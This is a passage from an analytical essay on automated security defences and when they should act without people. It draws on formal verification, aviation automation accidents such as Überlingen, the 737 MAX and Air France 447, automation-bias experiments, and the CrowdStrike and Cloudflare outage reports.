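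A specification can be wrong without anyone noticing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the correct value is 45. An AI system translated the statement into formal language but made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal statement is true whatever value it gives for 3ˣ⁺². A proof checker will correctly accept a proof of it, but that proof doesn't show that the original statement is true.

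The formal model may also fail to match the program. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers asked Claude to model how one real program keeps copies of its data consistent. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with the program. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress the work that still needs experts, but their examples are specific.

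Errors in the checker itself are a smaller worry. Lean, the checker that Google DeepMind used, has had bugs, but programmers have written several independent versions of its core, which are unlikely to share a bug, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

Nobody seems to have measured whether proofs lead to fewer break-ins. The head of the testing company Antithesis told Inc. Russia that his firm had spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and that its tests then found further defects in the code. If Claude had to repair a library before proving it safe, users are protected only after they install the repaired version, so slow patching is again a problem.

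### When enforcement works

| Measure | Decision it takes from people | Best measured effect | Work left to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic updates | Whether and when to install each patch | No direct measurement | Testing patches, listing machines, granting exemptions |
| Compulsory two-step login | Whether to turn it on | 50% fewer compromised accounts (Google) | Recognising a genuine request for a code |
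| Memory-safe languages | Whether each use of memory is safe | Over 99.9% fewer memory flaws per line of code | Checking unsafe passages, and all other kinds of flaw |
| Machine-checked proofs | Whether any input can cause a crash | 239 entry points proved, effect on break-ins unknown | Choosing the property and checking the model |

These differences may arise because enforcement works best where the right action is almost always the same and someone can specify it in advance. Memory safety fits this description very well. A program should never write outside its own memory, wherever it runs, so compiler developers can build in that rule once for everyone.

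An experiment by Anthropic shows how much a specification can help an AI model find bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule its designers meant it to follow. Such rules are often not written down. Using a method based on informal proofs, the model Claude Mythos 5 found eight of the bugs from the source code alone, and all 21 when the researchers also supplied the rule. When it reviewed the code without this method, it found 11 without the rule and 20 with it.

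This exaggerates the value of specifying rules in advance. The researchers knew which rule each bug had broken, so supplying that rule also told the model what to look for. A designer starting from nothing would have to write hundreds of rules without knowing which one would matter.

AI is also getting better at working out the rules. When reviewing code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models recalled many of the older bugs from their training, but scores still rose from zero to one to five on the nine bugs that no model could recall. Programmers may therefore have to specify less in future. But a model can work out a rule only if the source code gives some clue to it, and no program's source code would have revealed that students at the university often open tunnels.

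The proposed explanation fits patching poorly. Installing the patch is nearly always right, and that rule is simple to write down, yet many organisations still want a person to approve it because a rare bad update can stop work at a hospital or factory. When a compiler wrongly rejects a line of code, the programmer loses only a few minutes, and Rust provides a way around the rule in code marked `unsafe`. The harm an exception causes, and how easily someone can deal with it, seem to matter as much as how rare it is.

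The supercomputing centre's automatic blocking departs from the pattern in the other direction. Its blocks were often wrong, but the SOC kept using it, which makes sense if most of the wrong blocks did little harm.

Two-step login requires the same proof from everyone, so there is no need to judge whether a login from another continent comes from a thief or a scientist. This is useful for rule writers who lack context, but it works only if the thief cannot also obtain the proof.

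Tools that enforce rules can themselves have flaws. Anthropic's researchers found previously unknown bugs in the Rust compiler and in the part of Linux that checks small programs before letting them run inside the core of the system.

### Attackers who change their route

An attacker who cannot get in one way may try another. If a route accounts for a share s of break-ins, a measure blocks a share e of the attacks on that route, and a share r of the blocked attackers get in some other way, then total break-ins fall by

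s × e × (1 − r)

Suppose that stolen passwords account for 30% of a firm's break-ins and that two-step login stops 99% of those break-ins. That same 99% success rate reduces the firm's total break-ins by about 30% if all the blocked attackers give up, but by only about 15% if half of them find another way in.

Verizon's 2026 data breach report is the first in 19 years in which software flaws are the most common way for attackers to get in, and stolen login details have dropped to 13% of breaches, according to Information Security Buzz. Two-step login may have pushed attackers towards flaws, but there are other explanations. The number of flaws on CISA's list that organisations had to patch grew by nearly 50%, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Verizon's data sources also changed.

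The evidence from phishing is slightly more suggestive. Verizon found that people clicked on phishing sent to their phones about 40% more often than on phishing emails. Email filters have had decades to improve, but they cannot inspect phone calls. Extortion also now starts more often with criminals phoning employees and inventing a story to get access.

Android's figures may also reflect a shift toward other kinds of flaws. The published counts and percentages imply about 70 flaws other than memory errors in 2019 and about 114 in 2024, a rise of about 60%, while the total number of flaws roughly halved. Researchers who found fewer memory errors may have turned to other parts of the system, or Android may have grown. None of these companies has tracked what blocked attackers did next, so r remains unknown for all four measures.

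## The comparison with aviation and air traffic control

Supporters of automated security often point to airliners. *How agentic AI enables an autonomous SOC with minimal human involvement*, by Velisaris, proposes that security operations follow the path it says commercial aviation took in the mid-20th century, when machines took over the flying and pilots began to intervene only in limited situations. Software would handle the routine work of a security operations center (SOC), and analysts would become "SOC pilots" who choose when to get involved, mainly in new situations such as an attack on a previously unknown flaw. Velisaris works for IBM, which sells a system intended to make this possible.

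Velisaris adds that automation works well when a system is closed, meaning that the software has data on every relevant variable. His example is a large cloud company that needs few analysts because it understands every machine it runs. Most organisations lack that knowledge, so a program that should quarantine infected workstations but never servers can't act until it has identified the type of machine. IBM wants AI agents to make that identification. Velisaris concedes that nobody yet knows whether AI will put analysts in the pilot's seat.

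The comparison is worth testing because investigators have documented aviation's automation, good and bad, in far more detail than anyone has documented security's.

### How two aircraft get matching orders

Large airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic controllers and of the aircraft's own navigation equipment. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, describes it as a last resort for when other protections have failed.

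TCAS sends out radio queries, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and a directional aerial gives the bearing. Every second, the computer estimates how long it will be until the two aircraft are at their closest:

time remaining ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

At high altitude, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before two aircraft would be closest to each other, and issues an order at about 35 seconds. Two airliners approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots cover a quarter of a nautical mile each second, so the order comes when they are almost 9 miles apart. If they were closing at 300 knots, it would come at about 3 miles. A warning at a fixed distance would give the faster pair much less time to react.

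The order is always to change or limit vertical speed. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange data so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots should respond within five seconds, typically by climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute. TCAS keeps recalculating and can call for a faster climb or descent, or reverse the order. Once the danger has passed, it announces "clear of conflict".

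Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. TCAS does the first three, but on most aircraft the pilots still carry out the action.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 carrying 60 passengers were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point over southern Germany. The official German inquiry, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders.

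| Time (UTC) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller in Zurich starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, just as the Tupolev's crew begins to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
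| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down.

The controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. He was covering two workstations, one for a delayed Airbus bound for a regional airport. Technicians had switched his radar to a reduced mode, which removed the visual collision warning, and had turned off the main telephone line. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict two minutes before the collision and tried to phone him eleven times.

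The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, and if the Tupolev's crew had done the same, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other. But the BFU also found that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not acted. The crews had no clear rule about whether TCAS or the controller took precedence.

International guidance told pilots to use their "best judgement" when TCAS gave an order, and the Tupolev's operating manual described air traffic control as the most important protection against collision. The BFU objected that TCAS cannot work that way, because its order to one aircraft depends on the other following the matching order. Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever a controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. That is now the rule, and once a crew reports a TCAS order, the controller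 must not try to change the flight path of any aircraft involved.

The design changed too. TCAS could already reverse its orders when a crew did the opposite, but the version on these aircraft did so only if they were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev were descending together, too close in altitude to meet that condition. Version 7.1 detects this situation and reverses the order given to the complying aircraft. It also replaced the order "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". Some pilots had responded to the old order by climbing or descending faster when they should have slowed.

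BFU also recommended remedies that did not give machines more authority, such as keeping at least two controllers on duty in Zurich at all times and having the audible collision warning there continue until somebody acknowledged it. On the night of the accident, the warning sounded once, 32 seconds before the collision, and nobody in the room noticed it.

### Do pilots follow the orders?

Twenty years after Überlingen, many crews still don't follow TCAS orders. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data covering nine million flight hours to check how pilots responded. They classed 38% of orders as followed, and 58% as ignored or flown in the opposite direction. Compliance was much higher 12 seconds after the order, but pilots still flew almost a third of orders incorrectly. According to IFATCA, the international federation of controllers, 34% of responses were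 in the wrong direction. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with plain "climb" and "descend" orders never exceeded 30%, despite a generous margin for error.

These figures sound worse than the collision record, and EUROCONTROL admitted that the study was badly suited to showing whether disobeying the orders made flying less safe. Part of the explanation may be that most orders come in the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off. TCAS doesn't take into account that the autopilot is about to stop the climb, so it calculates that the climb will continue into the path of the aircraft above. Pilots often regard such orders as a nuisance, as SOC analysts do many of their alerts. The risk is the same, because a crew can't tell at the time whether an order is necessary.

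Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 to fly the avoidance manoeuvre without pilot action, partly because it feared that crews would respond too slowly or incorrectly, according to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in-flight pilot error persist*.

### A fighter that takes control from its pilot

The strongest case for removing people at the critical moment comes from fighter jets. A pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn, or become so absorbed in a target that they fly a working aircraft into a hillside. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) deals with both problems. It uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map to compare the jet's path with the ground around it, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. If a crash is imminent, the system takes over at the last instant and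 pulls the aircraft up.

The system is designed to wait this long. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter fleet, requires it to activate only when necessary. A system that interrupted pilots during ordinary low flying would itself be a hazard, and they would want to turn it off.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 saves and 13 pilots, presumably because the company counted later. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one of these pilots, a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 and survived because the system flew the recovery.

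The laboratory helped to develop Auto GCAS and Lockheed Martin builds it, so both have an interest in the count. Some of the pilots might have pulled up in time without it. Still, a save is easier to establish here than in security, because a recorder shows how fast the aircraft was approaching the ground and whether the pilot was responding. A SOC that blocks an address rarely learns what would have happened otherwise.

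The laboratory's estimate of the possible benefit is harder to check. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying into the ground and thinks the system can prevent 98% of those, or about 74% of all F-16 deaths (0.75 × 0.98). But Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes only 26% of aircraft losses to this cause. Pilots can often eject from a failing jet, but they won't eject if they don't know they are about to crash. Auto GCAS therefore reduces pilot deaths by a much larger share than aircraft losses.

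### The Boeing 737 MAX

Taking control from the pilot can also cause a crash. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to make it handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. If a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, according to the 2019 final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain corrected it with a switch on his control column, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. He corrected it more than twenty times before handing over to the first officer, who made weaker corrections. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing 189 people. The pilots' manual didn't describe MCAS. In March 2019 an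 Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar false reading, killing 157.

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. They turned off the motor that moved the tail, flew the rest of the way by hand and landed. The Ethiopian crew knew this remedy and tried it, but at their speed they could not move the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

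MCAS and Auto GCAS both act without the pilot asking, so the degree of automation doesn't explain why Auto GCAS saves crews while MCAS killed them. MCAS acted on a single unchecked sensor reading, acted again after the pilot had countered it, and was unknown to the crew. Boeing's redesign, which regulators began to approve in November 2020, addresses all three problems. The software now compares both sensors, stays off if they disagree, and acts only once per event. Pilots can always overpower it and now train for its failure.

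An automatic rule that isolates a server because of a single alert has the same weakness as the original MCAS, particularly if it isolates the server again each time an administrator reconnects it.

### Air France 447

MCAS kept operating on bad data, whereas the automation on Air France flight 447 stopped working when its data went bad. Both failures led to fatal crashes. The 2012 final report by BEA, the French accident investigators, describes what happened on flight 447.

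On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, where the wings lose lift because the nose is too high for the speed. The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots flying the aircraft had never trained to fly by hand at that altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

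The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. When the measured speed fell very low, the computer rejected the figure as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose was the right thing to do, but at times it brought the warning back. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

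This is close to what Bainbridge had predicted for operators who take over from automation only when something has gone wrong. But other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and landed safely, so the sudden handover made the accident more likely but not inevitable. The readings were wrong for only about a minute, and an aircraft that kept the same engine power and nose angle would have flown through the fault.

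This case counts directly against the idea of SOC analysts as pilots who step in when something new happens. An analyst who takes over because the software's data are wrong is out of practice and has the same wrong data.

### One flight plan and two identical systems

Automation that fails safely can still do serious harm. On 28 August 2023, one of the busiest days of the year for British airports, the computer that processes flight plans for the country's air traffic controllers shut itself down, and so did its backup. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traced both shutdowns to one valid flight plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Both systems had stopped about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

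The software needed to find where the flight would enter and leave British airspace. It searched for an exit point that was also in the airline's original plan. Two candidates were not in that plan because a European system had added them later. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. DVL was in the original plan too, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the flight would leave British airspace long before entering it. It treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself to avoid passing false data to controllers.

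The backup had its own power supply, data feed and room, but it ran the same software, so it failed in the same way when it received the same plan. Separate hardware protects against a broken part or a power cut, but not against a mistake in the code. The flight plan also stayed at the front of the queue, so each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the plan again and shut down.

Staff could still enter flight plans by hand, but at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 or so. NATS, the company responsible, cut flights to match. Nobody reported a safety incident, but the failure affected more than 700,000 people and cost between £75 million and £100 million. Engineers took over four hours to call the manufacturer, which found the solution in about half an hour.

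NATS had foreseen the problem of duplicate names and covered it in the specification, but the manufacturer's programmers left that requirement out of the software. Neither NATS's tests nor the manufacturer's caught the omission. The system processed more than 15 million flight plans before this combination occurred.

NATS estimated that keeping about 200 extra staff as a backup, to enter 80% of the normal volume by hand, would have cost £10.75 million a year. Even if they had prevented the entire loss, a failure of this size would have to happen every seven to nine years to justify the cost. NATS also expected that many more people typing would make many more errors. The review accepted this argument, but recommended that NATS reconsider which systems should have a backup with different software, and that it have suitably skilled engineers on site when traffic is heavy. On the day of the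 failure, the engineer who could fully restart the system was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive.

In all three failures the automation had bad data or misread good data. MCAS kept acting, the Airbus handed control to its crew, and the British system stopped. None of these responses is right everywhere, so the designer has to know what the people or machines affected can cope with.

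### Cockpit experiments

Accidents show what can happen but not how often, because investigators seldom study flights where everything worked. Experiments can compare people doing the same task with and without an automatic aid.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students perform a simplified flying task on a computer. The students kept a marker on target while watching a set of gauges, and had to respond when a gauge showed a problem. Half of them also had an automated aid that monitored the gauges and gave instructions. The researchers told everyone that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

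On six occasions the aid failed to mention a problem. Students using it responded correctly to these events 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time. The students had the correct information in front of them throughout. Both results are examples of automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

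Despite this result, the aid may still have done more good than harm overall. Suppose that people without an aid catch 97% of all problems, and that people with one catch everything it announces and 59% of what it misses. If the aid misses a share m of all problems, people using it miss 0.41 × m, compared with 3% for people without it. The aid helps as long as it misses less than about 7% of problems (0.03 ÷ 0.41), leaving aside the harm from its wrong recommendations. A good aid could easily meet that standard for familiar problems, but perhaps not for new kinds of attack.

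Students in a laboratory also have less training and much less to lose than an airline crew. But a year earlier, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had found both kinds of error among professional pilots in a simulator, so inexperience isn't the whole explanation.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments from several fields. As the degree of automation rose, people and machines together did better in routine operation, and people's workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people with more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. These harms seemed most likely once automation went beyond analysing information to choosing the action.

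The researchers combined the experiments by statistical significance, not effect size, so their work shows the direction of the trade-off but not how much performance people lose. Eighteen experiments are also few for locating a boundary. If the boundary is real, a SOC assistant that collects evidence would carry less risk than one that recommends closing the alert, even if a person makes the final decision in both cases.

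Whether more automation is worthwhile then depends on how often it fails. If it fails on a share p of occasions, gains G on each of the others and loses L on each failure, it pays when

(1 − p) × G > p × L

If a failure does 20 times as much harm as a routine success does good, automation is a net benefit as long as it fails less than once in 21 uses. The experimenters set the failure rate themselves, and airlines can estimate it from millions of flights. A security operations center can estimate it from past alerts, but only if next year's attacks resemble last year's.

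Sawyer and colleagues warn against blindly applying research on air traffic control to cyber defence, because a defender's display holds far more information than a controller's.

### How far security resembles flying

The biggest difference is that security has intelligent opponents. TCAS can detect another aircraft only if its transponder replies, and almost all of them do, since every crew wants to avoid a collision. EUROCONTROL describes a 2006 collision over Brazil in which a business jet's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing, so the TCAS of an approaching Boeing 737 could not detect the jet. All 154 people on the 737 died. An intruder in a network deliberately tries to avoid detection. Similarly, the flight plan that stopped the British system came up by chance, after more than 15 million others, but someone who had studied the software could have written such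 a plan on purpose.

Aviation has some adversaries too. EUROCONTROL's guide now covers false satellite signals, which can trigger false ground-proximity warnings and so suppress TCAS orders. But these signals interfere with a system whose designers could mostly assume cooperation.

Aviation systems can also rely on stable physics. A map of the terrain stays accurate for years, and an airliner can change its height only so fast, so a few seconds of tracking give a good idea of where it will be in half a minute. Nothing similar limits what a computer on a university network may do next. The closest equivalent is the closed system that Velisaris describes, where the owner knows every machine and what it should be doing, so the comparison with aviation is most convincing there.

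A new version of TCAS must meet an agreed international standard before it goes into service. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes simulations it ran with the US aviation regulator to find the limits of the collision-avoidance logic, including a test of the reversal change. A SOC can turn on a new detection rule without a regulator's approval. Certification doesn't guarantee safety, as the 737 MAX showed, but it requires someone to look for failures before the system enters service.

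Aviation is also slow to change its rules. A Boeing 747 and a DC-10 nearly collided over Japan in January 2001, when one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The Überlingen collision happened 17 months later. Experts proposed the new reversal logic in 2004, the standard followed in 2008, and version 7.1 did not become compulsory across Europe until December 2015. In the five years after Überlingen, EUROCONTROL counted eight more cases in European airspace in which the old logic failed to reverse. The successor to TCAS has taken even longer. American research on it began in 2009, and Europe approved it in March 2025. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* estimates from simulations that it will reduce the probability of a near-collision by about 20%. Responding to a new attack after 13 years would be of little use in computer security, so defenders have to change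 their rules faster than aviation does, with less testing, and accept more mistakes.

Accident reporting is one advantage of aviation that security could copy. BFU published a second-by-second account of events in both cockpits, and German law required it to look for ways to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. Anyone designing an automatic override can read how this one went wrong. Security teams rarely publish such detailed accounts. Researchers can also use radar to measure how crews across a whole region respond to TCAS, including when the responses do no harm. If SOCs pooled their records of automatic blocks, they could find out how often the blocks were wrong and what harm they did.

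Security has one advantage over flying because a computer can often stop safely. The crew of Air France 447 couldn't pause the flight to work out what was wrong. A SOC can disconnect an employee's laptop while an analyst investigates, so the case for acting automatically is stronger than in an aircraft, even if the software is less reliable than TCAS. The advantage disappears when stopping the machine would do serious harm. The British flight-plan system also had a safe default, but using it stranded people for days.

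Another problem with Velisaris's comparison is that aviation hasn't removed its people. Airliners still carry two pilots, and human controllers still keep aircraft apart. EUROCONTROL describes three layers of protection: route design and traffic limits, then separation by controllers, and only then collision avoidance. TCAS has authority for the few seconds when the other layers have failed. Its closest equivalent in security would be a rule that isolates a computer when malware starts encrypting its files, in a SOC where analysts still handle everything before and after. The record of TCAS and Auto GCAS supports such a rule, but it gives little support to a SOC that runs without people, because no airline or air traffic service has tried the equivalent.

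## Incident reports of automated defences that failed by themselves

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare published detailed technical accounts after their own defences caused worldwide outages. No attacker caused either failure. Both defences were brittle, meaning they worked well on the inputs their makers expected and failed badly on an unexpected one.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike, a security company, sells Falcon, a program that watches individual computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one update to Falcon crashed millions of Windows machines.

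The program on each computer is called the sensor. CrowdStrike also sends it detection rules, which are data that the sensor reads, so that customers get protection against a new kind of attack without waiting for a new version of the program. CrowdStrike's engineers write these rules. The fault behind the crash was in place for about five months before it did any damage:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor that could read a new type of rule, for attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of this type listed 21 fields to match, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
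2. Testing missed the mismatch. Every test rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed a 21st value. The first rules that customers received had the same wildcard and worked.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which had a real pattern in the 21st field.
4. A program called the Content Validator had checked both rules. It relied on the definition, assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, and passed them.
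5. On customers' computers, the sensor looked for the 21st value in a list of 20. It did not check the length of the list, so it took whatever came next in memory and treated it as the address of some text. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

An error like this in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect and block malware, and an error there crashes the whole machine. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Hospitals and airlines were among the victims. TechTarget's *If technology breaks, can you keep your business running?* cites an estimate by the analytics firm Parametrix that Fortune 500 companies lost $5.4 billion directly.

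CrowdStrike withdrew the file in under an hour and a half, too late for the computers that had already crashed. Falcon loads early when a computer starts, so that malware cannot get in first. A computer with the bad file could therefore crash again at every start, before it could download the corrected one. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* calls these repeated crashes reboot loops. Many organisations had to send someone to each machine to start it in a restricted mode and delete the file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that over 97% of the company's Windows sensors were online after five days and about 99% after ten.

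Outside certification did not help either, because Microsoft's programme tests each new version of the sensor only with the rules that exist at the time.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's machines relay traffic between websites and their visitors and filter out hostile requests. One filter uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file listing the traits, or features, it uses. Bot operators change their tactics quickly, so Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

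Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions, part of an effort to make the database more secure and reliable. At 11:05 UTC, engineers let users see information about some tables that they could already access. The query that built the feature file listed columns without specifying a database, so after the change it returned duplicates along with the original set.

The software that routes Cloudflare's traffic had reserved memory for 200 features, and the model used about 60. The new file contained more than 200. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, and does not explain the difference. The software checked the file's length, but its programmers had not written code to handle a failed check, so the software crashed. Visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

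Cloudflare's program was written in Rust, which rules out most memory errors. It rejected the file and shut down, whereas CrowdStrike's sensor, written in C++, read past the end of its list. Shutting down is safer if an attacker made the file, but it left the websites just as unavailable.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors, but engineers needed about two more hours to be confident that the file was responsible. They were updating the database cluster gradually, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the cluster ran the query. As a result, the network failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, also happened to go down, and some engineers suspected a large attack. They restored most traffic at 14:30 by sending out an older file, and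 the remaining services by 17:06.

### Would an approver have caught the fault?

| | CrowdStrike | Cloudflare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human mistake | Engineers defined 21 fields and wrote code that supplied 20 values | Engineers wrote a query that assumed only one database would ever answer |
| Missing check | No test compared the two numbers, and the sensor did not check the length of its list | No test compared the file with the limit before release, and the router could not continue without a valid file |
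| Automation that spread the fault | Delivery of new rules without a staged rollout | Delivery of a new file to the whole network every few minutes |

In both cases, a reasonable change exposed an old mistake. An engineer was entitled to put a pattern in the 21st field, and the new database permissions gave users accurate information. Such a mistake is a latent failure in Reason's model, and it is hard to find by looking at the change.

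Someone approving CrowdStrike's release would have seen two well-formed rules, a pass from the validator and a record of similar rules that had worked. To find the fault, they would have had to compare the definition of the rule type with the sensor's source code. Loading the new rules on one ordinary Windows computer would have been easier and more reliable, since the sensor crashed when it next had to apply them. CrowdStrike had previously stress-tested only the first rule of each type, but has since begun testing every new rule.

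At Cloudflare, an approver would have had to inspect 288 files a day, or about 105,000 a year, nearly all of them good. People are bad at watching for such rare events. An approver might still have noticed a file of twice the usual length if the screen displayed the length. But a program that can display the length can also check it against the limit of 200 every time.

Approval makes more sense for rare changes, such as the one to the database permissions. Even then, the reviewer would have needed to know about a query that another system ran. People were more useful afterwards, when they worked out what had happened and restored the old file.

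CrowdStrike's customers had too little control over when they received new rules, and the company has since given them more. An administrator who had delayed the rules by a few hours would have avoided the crash without having to find the fault, because other customers' computers would have crashed first.

### Staged rollout

A staged rollout deliberately uses that delay. Suppose CrowdStrike had sent the rules to 1% of the 8.5 million machines and waited an hour. About 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have withdrawn the file before it reached the other 8.4 million. The drawback is that those 8.4 million machines would also wait an hour for the protection of each good rule.

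Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often rules are faulty and how urgently customers need them. Ignoring the first group, which gets the rule at once either way, staging pays if

p × C > t × a × B

where p is the chance that a rule is faulty, C the cost of one crashed machine, t the delay in hours, a the chance per hour that a waiting machine suffers a break-in the rule would have prevented, and B the cost of that break-in. Suppose, with invented figures, that one rule in 10,000 is faulty, a crash costs £500 and a break-in £50,000. The left side is then 5p per machine. An hour's delay costs less than that as long as fewer than one waiting machine in a million suffers a preventable break-in, or about eight machines altogether.

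Most new rules would probably meet that test. A rule against an attack already spreading between companies might not, and CrowdStrike could reasonably shorten the wait for that rule. The calculation also treats 8.5 million simultaneous crashes as no worse than the same number spread over years. If they are worse, as with the common-mode failures described earlier, the case for staging is stronger.

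Ten machines would probably have been enough to reveal the CrowdStrike fault, but a larger first group helps to find rarer faults. A fault that affects one machine in 10,000 would crash eight or nine in a group of 85,000, though engineers might still mistake those for ordinary crashes. The first group also has to resemble the rest, which is difficult when the rest includes hospital computers, because nobody wants to test new rules on them.

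CrowdStrike now sends rules to successively larger groups and pauses after each to check for crashes or a jump in false positives. But a staged rollout contains a fault only if it covers the file that carries the fault. Cloudflare was introducing its database change gradually, yet each updated part of the database could produce a file that went to the entire network. The gradual rollout did not contain the fault and made it harder to diagnose.

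### Failing open and failing closed

A defence fails open if traffic passes unchecked when the defence breaks, and fails closed if everything stops. Cloudflare's outage included examples of both:

- The newer version of its routing software failed closed, and returned errors to visitors.
- Its login service, Access, also failed closed. Most people who tried to log in saw an error page, and none of them reached the application behind it.
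- Its email filter lost one source of information about senders and kept delivering mail. It caught less spam, so it failed partly open.

An older version of the routing software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who had written rules to block bots using this score turned away large numbers of real visitors from their websites, while those who did not use the score were unaffected.

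Whether a defence should fail open or closed depends on what it protects. An online shop might prefer a few hours of bots to a few hours without customers, but a company's login page should not admit everyone when the software that checks them crashes. People also tend to notice when a defence fails closed, while a filter that fails open can go unnoticed for months. An attacker who knows that a defence fails open also has a reason to make it fail.

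People sometimes overrule the designer's choice. During the outage, some Cloudflare customers restored their websites by routing visitors around Cloudflare, which also removed its protection. Krebs on Security (2025) published a list of questions for organisations to ask afterwards, including who had approved these emergency changes and whether anyone planned to reverse them.

Running the defence with an older file or one fewer rule is often better than either option. Cloudflare's engineers ended the outage by restoring an earlier file, and the software could have done this by itself if it had kept the last file that worked. The filter would have been a few minutes or hours out of date. CrowdStrike's sensor could have skipped one rule and applied the others if it had checked the length of the list. The company added this check six days after the crash.

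### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Staging and testing both take time, and AI has made that delay riskier. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) announced fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker without a password run code on a server, and urged all PHP users to update immediately.

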